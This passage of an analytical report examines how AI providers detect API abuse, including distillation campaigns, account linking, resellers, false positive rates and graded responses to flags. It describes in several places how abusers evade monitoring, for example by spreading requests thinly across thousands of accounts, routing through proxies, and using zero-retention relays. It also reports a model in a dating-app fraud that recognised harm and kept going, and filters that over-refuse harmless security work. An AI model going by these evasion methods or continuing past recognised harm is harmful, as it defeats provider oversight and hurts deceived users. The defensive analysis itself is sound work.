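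All the wordings in a flood are meant to get the same answer, so they must stay close in meaning, much as the altered pictures must stay close to the original photograph. The sub-questions in a decomposed task don't have to be similar, and a useful set tends to be varied, because asking two very similar sub-questions yields little more than asking one. A rule that measures similarity will therefore give low scores to many of the decompositions that matter most.

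The harmful tasks that Pramod and colleagues collected also have at most 13 sub-requests each, which is too few for some rules. Even if all 13 were nearly identical, which they are not, a rule that averages the distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries would include at least 38 unrelated ones, and these would keep the average high.

Blacklight's rule needs only one match, but loosening the threshold enough to connect the false job applicants' cover letters with their interview answers would also connect the requests of nearly everyone looking for a job.

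The buffer that Brown and colleagues tested ranks requests by how harmful each looks, so it does not rely on similarity. It works if an abuser's sub-questions score somewhat higher on average than that person's other requests. *Magnet* proposes judging the answers together, which would not require the sub-questions to score higher.

### What laboratory traffic leaves out

The innocent histories in these experiments are mostly artificial. Chen and colleagues measured their false positive rate on pictures in random order, and Brown and colleagues assembled their simulated users from sampled prompts. A real customer's requests resemble each other, which can greatly change the false positive rate, as it did when Juuti and colleagues replaced random pictures with a car's photographs. Corll used real conversations from WildChat but excluded any with a message marked toxic, which probably removed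 some of the innocent conversations most likely to look suspicious, such as those of crime novelists.

Abuse is also probably far more common in these tests than on a live service. One in 18 of Corll's conversations was an attack, which is why 81.5% of the flags were correct. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, with the same recall and false positive rate, only 7% of the flags would be correct.

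The most serious omission is heavy legitimate automation. None of the language model tests in the table includes an innocent principal like the courier firm with its delivery notes or the people-search company with its nightly tests. Khilar's simulated benchmark runs did cover one such case. Luo and colleagues had plenty of real automation in their data but labelled all of it as abuse, so flagging a harmless translation script improved their detector's score.

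## What providers report from live services

Live services handle innocent traffic that most of the experiments left out, such as delivery notes, nightly tests and labelling jobs. Providers report some of the abuse they catch but publish very little about this innocent traffic. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described abuse cases in 2026, and most of the large cases concern distillation.

### Three laboratories in February

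In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic saw that the prompts were repetitive and narrowly focused, as with the data-analyst prompt. Other signals appeared only when it compared accounts. DeepSeek's campaign was about 1% of the total, but its accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times, as if software were dividing one workload among them. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

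Anthropic could infer from the prompts what the senders wanted, but not who they were. To identify them, it used network addresses, other metadata and, in some cases, information from companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans.

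Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A rule that compares each principal with its own past would flag this shift, but it would also flag many honest customers, because developers often try a new model on the day it comes out.

Anthropic didn't publish a detection rate, thresholds or a count of the innocent accounts it investigated. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so these accounts broke its rules whatever they asked. It could have banned many of them for a false identity or a forbidden location alone, and it didn't say how much the prompts added to that evidence.

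Anthropic is also not a neutral source, because it competes with the three laboratories and used the disclosure to argue for American export controls on chips. OpenAI later made a similar accusation against people linked to Moonshot. This lends the claim some support, but the providers share indicators and may not have reached their findings independently. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Moonshot denied in July that distillation had produced its Kimi K3 model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

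Correctly detecting distillation does not show that it is unauthorized. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that some developers, including OpenAI, offer business customers distillation tools. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a commentary on Anthropic's disclosure, calls most distillation "rather benign" and describes it as using a model to process and refine existing data. Such work would look much like the retailer's work on its fifty thousand customer reviews.

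### Large campaigns with few requests per account

Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories in September 2026. The largest, which it blamed on operators affiliated with Alibaba, produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July. It averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day and peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The operators wanted Claude's reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer. Their software added the same prompt to every request.

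A prefix tree or a suffix array can easily find a passage that recurs in millions of requests, but deciding whether the passage is suspicious is harder because its rarity weight depends on which accounts the provider has already linked. At a provider with a million principals, a passage used by 3,500 separate accounts has a weight of ln(1,000,000/3,500), or about 5.7, so it looks like a moderately popular template. If the provider knows that the accounts belong to one principal, the weight is 13.8.

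Anthropic's other totals had also grown. It attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about eighty times DeepSeek's total in February. The laboratories may have distilled more, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting their activity and linking their accounts. Its figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and they exclude any campaign it did not detect.

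Google's main example, described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), is a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to obtain the reasoning of Google's Gemini model. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, and Google inferred from this variety that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. A rule that looked for many requests on few subjects could easily have missed the campaign. Google says that its systems recognised it in real time and quotes an instruction from the prompts, so wording repeated across them may have been a better clue than their subjects. Google attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the world.

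OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a smaller campaign that began at a low volume in early July. On 24 and 25 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with a suspicious pattern from more than 4,000 users. It then searched for related prompts and found them across a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July.

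These campaigns seem less conspicuous when the published totals are divided by the number of accounts. The table includes three other cases from Anthropic's September report. Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, and Xiaomi are Chinese companies that develop language models.

| Campaign | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
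| Zhipu, one operation in June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, requests from its own customers | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
| OpenAI's case, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 | About 2 |

Many small businesses send more than 860 requests a day, and many people send more than 13 in a single conversation. The averages hide some variation, since a few accounts may have sent most of the requests. Even so, no sensible limit on one account's volume would have caught the last three campaigns. Most methods that judge an account by its history would also work poorly on one that sends four requests in two days. Chen and colleagues' image detector, for example, needed 50 earlier queries before it could compare anything.

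The test run of over twelve thousand attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning would have taken about six minutes at the peak rate of the Alibaba campaign. A search for near-copies might have linked few of the attempts, because their techniques differed. Counting refusals for the same kind of request would probably have worked better, and catching the run early might have prevented the larger campaign that followed.

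### Joining accounts into one principal

To see such a campaign as one stream, the provider has to work out which accounts belong together. The published cases mention four kinds of evidence, each of which innocent accounts can also share:

| Evidence | Reported example | Innocent reason for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods | Several teams use one company card |
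| Network | A reseller's logins came through proxies that a banned group of accounts also used | Students use one university network |
| Timing | DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic | Many firms schedule jobs on the hour |
| Prompt structure | OpenAI found related prompts across more than 15,000 users | Strangers use the same coding tool |

No provider has published its method of combining this evidence, but one simple method uses the rarity weight. The software lists what each pair of accounts has in common and weights each shared item by its rarity. If only two of a million accounts use a certain payment card, a match on that card has a weight of ln(1,000,000/2), or about 13.1. If 20,000 of them use a certain network address, a match on that address has a weight of only 3.9. The software adds the weights for each pair, links the two accounts if the total passes a threshold, and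 treats each connected set of accounts as a possible principal.

The threshold has to be very strict because there are so many pairs of accounts. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, so even if unrelated accounts passed the threshold by coincidence only once in every billion pairs, the software would still link about 500 unrelated pairs. If one network controlled 20,000 of the accounts, there would be 19.6 billion pairs with one account inside the network and one outside. About 20 innocent accounts would therefore be linked to the network, and a provider that banned the whole connected set would ban them too.

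Adding the weights also assumes that the matches are independent, and for accounts from a reseller they are not. Laboratories usually reach Claude through proxy services, which create accounts in bulk and resell access to them. One service may register a thousand accounts with the same cards, run them through the same machines and rent them to fifty unrelated customers. The accounts would match on payment, network and timing because the same service created them, and none of these matches would show whose requests the accounts carry.

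Prompt structure is better evidence of who is actually sending the requests, but relying on it alone causes the opposite mistake of grouping unrelated people, such as the cover-letter website's visitors, who share only a template. A provider can be more confident that accounts are connected when both the text of their prompts and their account details link them. For example, if 300 accounts send the same rare prompt and nearly all of them share a small set of payment cards, a popular template is an unlikely explanation.

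Missing some of a campaign's accounts leaves part of the campaign running. Alibaba's operators used two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so labelling the pool "Alibaba" would have been only partly right. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish account of a later OpenAI post, says that OpenAI likewise acts against a whole network of accounts once it has confirmed a violation.

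### Accounts that carry many people's requests

A reseller's account relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic noticed the account because one customer had used Claude for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

Someone who took the account's history for one person's work would see a virologist with unusually varied other interests. Any suspicion about the grant application would fall on a dozen people who had nothing to do with it. The application was itself ambiguous, since it focused on weakening the virus, and Claude helped with it without triggering a block.

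Mixing customers can also conceal an abuser. In the earlier address example, 10% of an abusive principal's requests and 2% of an ordinary principal's linked a named person with a home address. Suppose thirteen customers send equal traffic through one account and one of them is compiling addresses. About 2.6% of the account's requests then contain such a link. The running total falls by about 0.04 per request, almost as fast as an ordinary principal's, and would never reach the upper boundary however long the abuser continued.

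In February, Anthropic reported that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which made detection harder.

Some relayed requests come from people who do not know their requests are being relayed. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, displayed Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One of those customers, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Someone profiling the account would attribute this request to Moonshot's relay, although the customer believed they were using Kimi.

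The prompts in such a campaign are real questions from real users, so they need not be repetitive or narrow. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A laboratory that gets its training data this way may never send Claude a request itself. The provider can still look for intermediaries that record and sell conversations, but the requests will contain only what ordinary users asked.

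A stolen API key causes a similar confusion, because a thief is sending requests as a principal that is an innocent company. CUSUM is meant for this situation. Anthropic describes criminals who obtained a victim's AI keys through the victim's software vendors and used one of them for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations.

Like the reseller's relay, a legitimate application such as a cover-letter website can send many unrelated users' requests under one key. An honest business can pass along an identifier for each visitor, as Microsoft allows, so that the provider can judge the visitors separately. An unauthorised reseller has no reason to do this, so the provider can only try to separate the reseller's customers by subject, language and time of day, which is guesswork when two of them have similar interests.

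### When the provider keeps no history

Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers after it has replied. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but it removes the material that stateful detection needs. A per-request classifier can still judge each request as it arrives, but the provider cannot cluster the texts or have an analyst read them afterwards.

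The provider could still keep a running total, if its agreement with the customer allows that, but nobody could check an alarm such as the courier firm's.

Anthropic found a case that combined all three obstacles. In May 2026, its biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but the content and a link to a military research institute led Anthropic to investigate. It found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, and that hid their requests behind a zero data retention service.

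The single block, which involved one grant application, mattered mainly because the investigation that followed uncovered the platform, its developers and the relays they used. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that retained no data. The platform also began to send sensitive biology requests to other companies' models, so Anthropic would have fewer refusals to count.

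Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biological help requires information about accounts and institutions, and enough data retention to identify misuse. Its cases strongly support the need for account and institutional information, because the text of a request often wasn't enough to determine whether it was misuse. Requiring retention also has a downside for customers who chose zero retention for ordinary reasons, but Anthropic's cases can't be used to measure it because they don't cover those customers.

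### Fake dating apps

The September report also describes a large fraud that did not resemble a paraphrase flood. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and pose as people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most about 94 per person.

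The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. According to Anthropic, no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

Grouping paraphrases would not have helped. The messages were replies to thousands of people about different things, so they would have roughly one wording per answer, as in the labelling job. Few of them would lie near refused requests, because Claude hardly ever refused. The persona instructions might appear as a fixed fragment, but a legitimate companion app would have one too.

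The whole history of these conversations might not have been enough either. An honest app that tells its users they are talking to software can send the same messages as a fraudulent one. The decisive fact was in the apps' advertising. But the studio had also used Claude for programming, and Anthropic saw documentation of features that behaved differently while an app store was reviewing the app. Linking the programming accounts with the conversation accounts would therefore have added evidence that neither had alone. Anthropic doesn't say whether it found the studio this way.

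A small number of the sampled cases did show signs of harm. In these, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user had mentioned serious illness or acute distress, and continued anyway. Even if this happened in only one message in 10,000, Claude would have produced about 236 such notes in two weeks. A monitor that collected them across all the studio's accounts might have revealed a pattern too rare to notice in any one conversation.

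*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar fraud. OpenAI banned a network of accounts, run from Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and combined manual prompts with an automated chatbot. An earlier OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of tasks such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website. Whether such a task is abusive depends on its context and may have nothing to do with repetition.

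### Repeated dangerous requests

These accounts rarely describe repeated attempts at one dangerous request. None describes someone sending thousands of rewordings of a refused question, as in the Jane Roe case, to get a weapon recipe or a person's address. The test run of twelve thousand requests is the most similar in form, but the laboratory wanted Claude's reasoning for training.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that a China-based group it calls UNC795 used Gemini several days a week to do research, correct its code and develop tools for breaking into computers. The group's activity triggered safety systems, and Gemini did not comply with its attempts to create capabilities that Google's policy forbids. Google does not say how many attempts the group made or whether it kept rewording the same request.

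In Anthropic's biological cases, users persisted without repeating themselves much. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about work on bird flu that Anthropic considered highly concerning. The messages covered planning, data analysis and writing, as in any research project. All of them went to Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the company's classifiers block such work on its stronger models. A rule for detecting clusters of activity around refused requests would have found little.

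Google also describes HONESTCUE, malware that sends Gemini a hard-coded prompt and receives part of a program in reply. Google considers the prompt unlikely to seem malicious to anyone who doesn't know where it comes from. Because the prompt is fixed, it would make a good signature once an analyst had found a copy of the malware. The prompt is a recurring fragment unrelated to distillation, but Google found it by studying samples of the malware and doesn't report detecting it from traffic.

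The scarcity of such cases is weak evidence that floods of dangerous requests are rare. Anthropic says that it chose notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and a crude flood that its filters stopped would be neither notable nor novel. Providers may also prefer not to publish details that would help others repeat an attempt. Anthropic adds that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated users, while more capable ones hide their purpose. A provider therefore can't learn much from the public record about how many floods of this kind to expect, and has to use its own data to set a threshold for them.

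### What changed after new defences

In October 2026, Anthropic said that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted had fallen by 90% to 99%, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, and it named Z.ai as a company that had tried to distil Claude. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

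The figure combines the effects of detection and product changes, and the published result does not separate them. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude's reasoning and made it harder for proxy networks to probe that reasoning repeatedly. Restricting access reduces what a distiller gets from each request even if nobody recognises the distiller, but the provider has to detect a network to block it.

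It also counts only reasoning, so a distiller could still collect as many of Claude's ordinary answers as before without affecting it. It misses undetected distillers too, unless Anthropic has some way to estimate how much they take. Part of the fall may have come from distillers switching to other models. In September, Anthropic reported that Zhipu had given up on copying the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff considered weaker.

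OpenAI published a more precise result in November, but it does not measure the detection of accounts. *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. OKDIARIO adds that the test used six attacking models, which adapted to the system's responses. In a second test, which targeted reasoning from the current request, the attackers' success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

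These numbers compare two models as well as two sets of safeguards. OpenAI had trained the newer model to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, added classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and changed the API so that reasoning stays tied to the conversation that produced it. All three measures work on a single request or conversation and need no history of the principal. Together they stopped nearly all the attacks OpenAI tried, but the test doesn't show which contributed most or how they would perform against attacks that OpenAI's software did not generate.

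OpenAI searches for coordinated campaigns separately, using signals from requests and accounts. The only figures for that search are enforcement counts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI took action each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts linked to unauthorised distillation, and that the pace rose significantly over the summer. The rise could reflect better detection, more abuse or a looser rule for taking action. OpenAI would need to know how many abusive accounts it missed to calculate a detection rate, and how many of the accounts it acted against were innocent to calculate precision.

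Better protection of each request makes the search for campaigns more manageable. If the success rate falls from 54% to 0.2%, a distiller who sends a million requests would get about 2,000 successes instead of 540,000, which is probably too few to justify the expense. But a sender who needs only one success would still have a 95% chance of getting it within about 1,500 requests at the 0.2% rate, assuming independent attempts. The accounts in OpenAI's July case could have sent that many in a few hours.

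## Wrongly flagged users and the response to a flag

When abuse is rare, a rule that flags only a small share of innocent principals can still be wrong about most of the principals it flags. Suppose a provider has 10 million principals, one in 10,000 of them abusive, and a rule flags 90% of the abusive principals and 0.1% of the innocent ones. It flags 900 of the 1,000 abusers and about 10,000 innocent people and firms. Its precision, the share of flagged principals that are abusive, is about 8%.

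### Base rates and precision

Precision is low here because innocent principals heavily outnumber abusive ones. Let *b* be the base rate (the share of all principals that are abusive), *d* the share of abusive principals that the rule flags, and *f* the share of innocent principals that it flags. Bayes' theorem then gives

precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

| False positive rate per principal | Abusers flagged | Innocents flagged (approx.) | Precision |
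|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Better detection hardly helps. A rule that caught all 1,000 abusers at the 0.1% rate would have a precision of 9%.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the same arithmetic to software that detects intrusions in computer logs. He imagined a small site with 100,000 logged events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even software that caught both would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real.

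Axelsson found no experiments on how computer security staff react to false alarms, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. By that standard, a provider's reviewers would soon stop trusting the 0.01% rule in the table.

Axelsson compared published detectors with his requirement. Those that flag unusual behaviour did worst, with false alarm rates at least ten times too high, while some that look for known signatures came close to meeting it. He doubted that the results would carry over to live networks, and they are now very old. Still, behavioural abuse profiles probably also produce more false alarms than signatures do, because volume and similarity measure what is unusual, while an analyst has already connected a signature with abuse.

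All these precisions depend on a base rate that providers have to guess. If one principal in 100,000 were abusive, the rule that flags 0.001% of innocent principals would have a precision of 47% instead of 90%. The base rate, and therefore the precision, also depends on the unit counted. At a service with 10 million accounts, the roughly 24,000 in Anthropic's February disclosure would alone make the base rate about 1 in 420, and a rule that flagged 0.1% of innocent accounts would have a precision of 68%. That figure makes the rule look better than it is, because a campaign's accounts behave alike and the rule may catch or miss most of them together.

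A provider can raise the base rate by applying a rule only where abuse is more common. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains a restriction on how developers may edit a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning. The company first applied it to accounts created from 31 August 2026, where it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse, and later to all accounts on its newest models. If one new account in 1,000 were abusive, the 0.1% rule would have a precision of 47% among new accounts. The disadvantage is that honest new users face restrictions because of other new users' abuse. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses and offers developers other ways to make common edits.

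### Errors per request and per principal

A filter with a low false positive rate per request can still flag most innocent principals who send many requests. As with the image detector that Chen and colleagues tested, an error rate of 0.1% per request gives an innocent principal who sends 1,000 requests a 63% chance of at least one flag if errors are independent. If all 10 million principals sent that many, the filter would flag about 6.3 million innocent ones. Even if it caught every abuser, only about one in 6,300 flagged principals would be abusive.

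Requiring several flags protects innocent principals less well than it would if errors were independent, because each principal's requests tend to be alike and errors therefore cluster on particular principals. With independent errors, only about one innocent principal in 100,000 would collect eight or more flags in 1,000 requests. Suppose instead that one innocent principal in 100 works on viruses, and that the filter wrongly flags 2% of those principals' requests and 0.08% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still about 0.1% of requests, but the virologists average 20 flags each, so nearly all of them reach eight. The rule then flags about 100,000 innocent principals, or 1% of them, which is a thousand times the rate expected if errors were independent.

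A rate per principal also needs a stated time period, since a rule that flags a new random sample of 0.1% of innocent principals every month will flag about 119,000 of them in a year.

Acting on one flag can still be sensible if the consequence is mild. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposes that people audit the most suspicious 0.1% of requests to a model with specialist biology knowledge. If the monitor has only a 5% chance of catching each dangerous request, a user who needs to send 100 of them has a 99.4% chance of being caught. By the same calculation, an innocent biologist who sends 100 requests has about a 10% chance that somebody reads one of them. That rate may be acceptable for audits but would be far too high for bans.

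### Who gets flagged by mistake

The table lists the innocent principals most exposed to these errors, with the information that could clear each of them.

| Innocent principal | Likely cause of the flag | Information that could clear the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Many requests near refused ones | An agreed plan for the tests |
| Evaluation team | High volume, identical instructions | The benchmark's name and the test dates |
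| Labelling firm | High volume on one subject | The client and the purpose of the labels |
| Templated product | A fixed fragment in every request | An identifier for each end user |
| Class on one network | Linked accounts, similar questions | The assignment |
| Person writing in a second language | Several wordings of a refused question | What the person was trying to ask |

A nurse who writes in her second language might ask how much of a painkiller is dangerous, get a refusal, and assume that her English was the problem. She rewords the question four times, and each version closely resembles a refused request. If the model also refuses harmless questions more often in her language, she has more occasions to reword. A provider should therefore measure its false positive rate separately for each language, because an average based mostly on English requests would hide the difference.

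TokenKarma, a blog relaying a TechCrunch report, quotes two security researchers who complained about the strict filter on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, released in June 2026. Valentina Palmiotti said that the model rejected anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of Magnet Forensics said that it treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work. In Anthropic's developer guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) call the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and acknowledge that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

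These complaints are about blocked requests, but if a user's profile counts refusals, the same errors would also make that user's history look suspicious. The provider can reduce this problem by giving refusals less weight in categories where the filter often makes mistakes.

### Published error rates and charges

Anthropic has published error rates for its filters, but these don't measure how often it accuses an innocent customer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that guard against attempts to get weapons knowledge from a model. An early version refused too much. The updated version raised refusals by 0.38%, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes the paper as calling this an absolute increase in refusals of production traffic, meaning real requests.

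So the 0.38% is a rate per request. Some of the extra refusals may have been correct. If all of them were independent mistakes, an innocent principal sending 1,000 requests would have a 98% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

Anthropic later split the work between two classifiers. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange. It passes anything suspicious to a second, more accurate classifier instead of refusing it, so it can wrongly flag more exchanges without inconveniencing anyone.

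In October 2026, Anthropic claimed a false positive rate of less than 0.1% for its defences against distillation. The Reuters report in The Straits Times doesn't say whether this is a share of requests or accounts. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the figure is for a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. The article lists account bans separately, along with usage caps and charges for blocked requests. So the rate is probably a share of innocent requests, and it can't be used to estimate how many bans are wrong.

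Clubic, a French technology site, adds that Anthropic banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began and that the evidence for its safeguards comes from internal evaluations. None of the three reports estimates how many of the tens of thousands of banned accounts were innocent. Even if 99% of bans were correct, 100 of every 10,000 banned accounts would be innocent. Such fast bans also give honest customers very little time to explain themselves, for example when a team has just opened an account to run a benchmark.

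Some mistaken refusals now cost the customer money. In June, Anthropic stopped billing API customers for refusals that arrived before any output (Anthropic, 2026). According to Clubic, it has charged for some of these again since 24 September, to make repeated extraction attempts more expensive. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists three charged categories: biology, the development of competing models, and requests for Claude's internal reasoning. Refusals before any output remain free in cybersecurity and in a general category for other harms.

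Anthropic chose the three categories because it measures low volumes of false positives in them. A low volume does not guarantee a low rate among the people affected. If few customers work in biology, a biology classifier can make few mistakes in total and still constantly block a virologist's requests.

The charge for one refused request is small, but repeated refusals can be expensive. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give a price of $10 per million tokens for Fable 5.1, so a refused request of 2,000 input tokens costs two cents. A developer's template that asks for a "reasoning" field in every answer can trigger the extraction category, and 50,000 refusals would cost that developer $1,000. An operation that sent 3 million such requests in a day, about the peak of the Alibaba campaign, would owe $60,000 if the classifier refused them all. Heavy senders therefore bear most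 of the charges, provided their payment cards are genuine.

### How large a test has to be

If a provider tests a rule on a sample of *n* innocent principals and finds no false positives, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *f* and errors are independent, the probability of finding no false positives is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, or roughly e to the power −*nf*, which is about 5% when *nf* is 3.

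To show that a rule wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of innocent principals, it must be tested on 3,000 of them without a single error. Showing a rate below 0.001% takes 300,000 with no errors, or about 474,000 with one. A rule whose true rate is exactly 0.001% would average three errors among 300,000 principals and so would nearly always fail the test, which means a rule has to be considerably better than the target to have a good chance of passing.

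At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 300,000 principals contains about 30 abusers, and the rule should flag about 27 of them. Reviewers need to read only the flagged cases and decide whether each one is abusive. But if they tend to trust the rule, they may record false positives as abusers, and the rule will appear to have no false positives.

The composition of the sample matters as much as its size. If 300,000 principals include only 300 evaluation teams, a test with no errors shows only that the error rate among those teams is below about 1%, an upper bound a thousand times higher than the one for the whole sample. The provider should sample such groups heavily because the rule is most likely to flag them.

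### When the evidence justifies acting

How much precision a provider needs depends on what it does after a flag. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged principal is abusive, *h* the harm that a response averts if the principal is abusive, and *c* the cost of the response if the principal is innocent. Acting has an expected benefit of *ph* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, so the provider should act when

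*p* > *c*/(*c* + *h*)

A wrongful ban can stop a company's product from working. If it does 20 times as much harm as a correct ban prevents, the provider should ban only when *p* exceeds 95%. An identity check takes an innocent customer a few minutes. If that does a tenth as much harm as a correctly targeted check prevents, the provider should require the check when *p* exceeds 9%. The table adds some milder and intermediate responses, all with invented ratios. Its last column gives the largest number of innocent principals that a rule may flag if it catches 900 abusers.

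| Response | *c*/*h* (invented) | Act when *p* exceeds | Innocents per 900 abusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the requests | 0.02 | 2% | 45,000 |
| Human review | 0.05 | 5% | 18,000 |
| Identity check | 0.1 | 9% | 9,000 |
| Temporary pause | 2 | 67% | 450 |
| Ban | 20 | 95% | 45 |

The 0.1% rule has a precision of 8%, which justifies slowing or human review but narrowly misses the standard for an identity check. The 0.01% rule, at 47%, justifies an identity check, and the 0.001% rule, at 90%, justifies a pause. None of them justifies a ban by itself. A rule for automatic bans would have to flag fewer than about 0.00045% of innocent principals, and showing this would require testing it on nearly 670,000 of them without a false positive.

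However, precision is an average over all flagged principals, and the provider decides about each one separately. Of 1,000 principals that the 0.001% rule flags, 800 might each have a 99% chance of being abusive and the other 200 a 54% chance. Precision would be 90%, but the provider could reasonably ban the 800 and check the 200 further. About eight of the bans would be wrong.

Both *c* and *h* also vary between cases. A request that could help someone make a biological weapon has a very large *h*, which lowers the threshold for every response. If a banned abuser can return within days through another account, as the operator of one biology platform did, the ban averts less harm and the threshold rises. A quick appeal lowers *c*. If it cut *c* for a wrongful ban from 20*h* to 10*h*, the threshold would fall from 95% to 91%.

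Waiting for more evidence raises *p*, but the abuse continues in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Suppose the provider acts only if the 0.1% rule flags a principal in two separate weeks. If each week's errors were independent, the rule would flag 810 abusers and about 10 innocents, for a precision of 99%. But waiting doesn't clear innocent principals whose normal behaviour always looks suspicious, such as a labelling firm that does the same work every week. If a tenth of the 10,000 innocents flagged in the first week repeat their behaviour in the second, about 1,000 remain flagged and precision is only 45%.

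### From a silent trial to a ban

A provider can begin with a silent trial, in which it records whom the rule would flag but takes no action against them. Reviewers read a sample of the flags, estimate the rule's precision and look for groups of innocent users that its designers overlooked. The trial does little harm to users beyond the loss of privacy from the review, and unlike most published experiments, it uses real traffic.

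Slowing a principal's requests limits the damage from a flood of requests and rarely affects a person typing by hand. It can make an evaluation team miss a deadline, so the provider should tell the principal about the slowdown.

Rerouting is also a mild response. Redwood Research suggests refusing moderately suspicious requests or sending them to a weaker model, at a much lower threshold of suspicion than for a human audit. In its example, auditors read the most suspicious 0.2% of requests, while software refuses or reroutes the top 2%. Developers can choose a similar setup for many Claude models, in which another Claude model answers a request that the first model's classifier has blocked.

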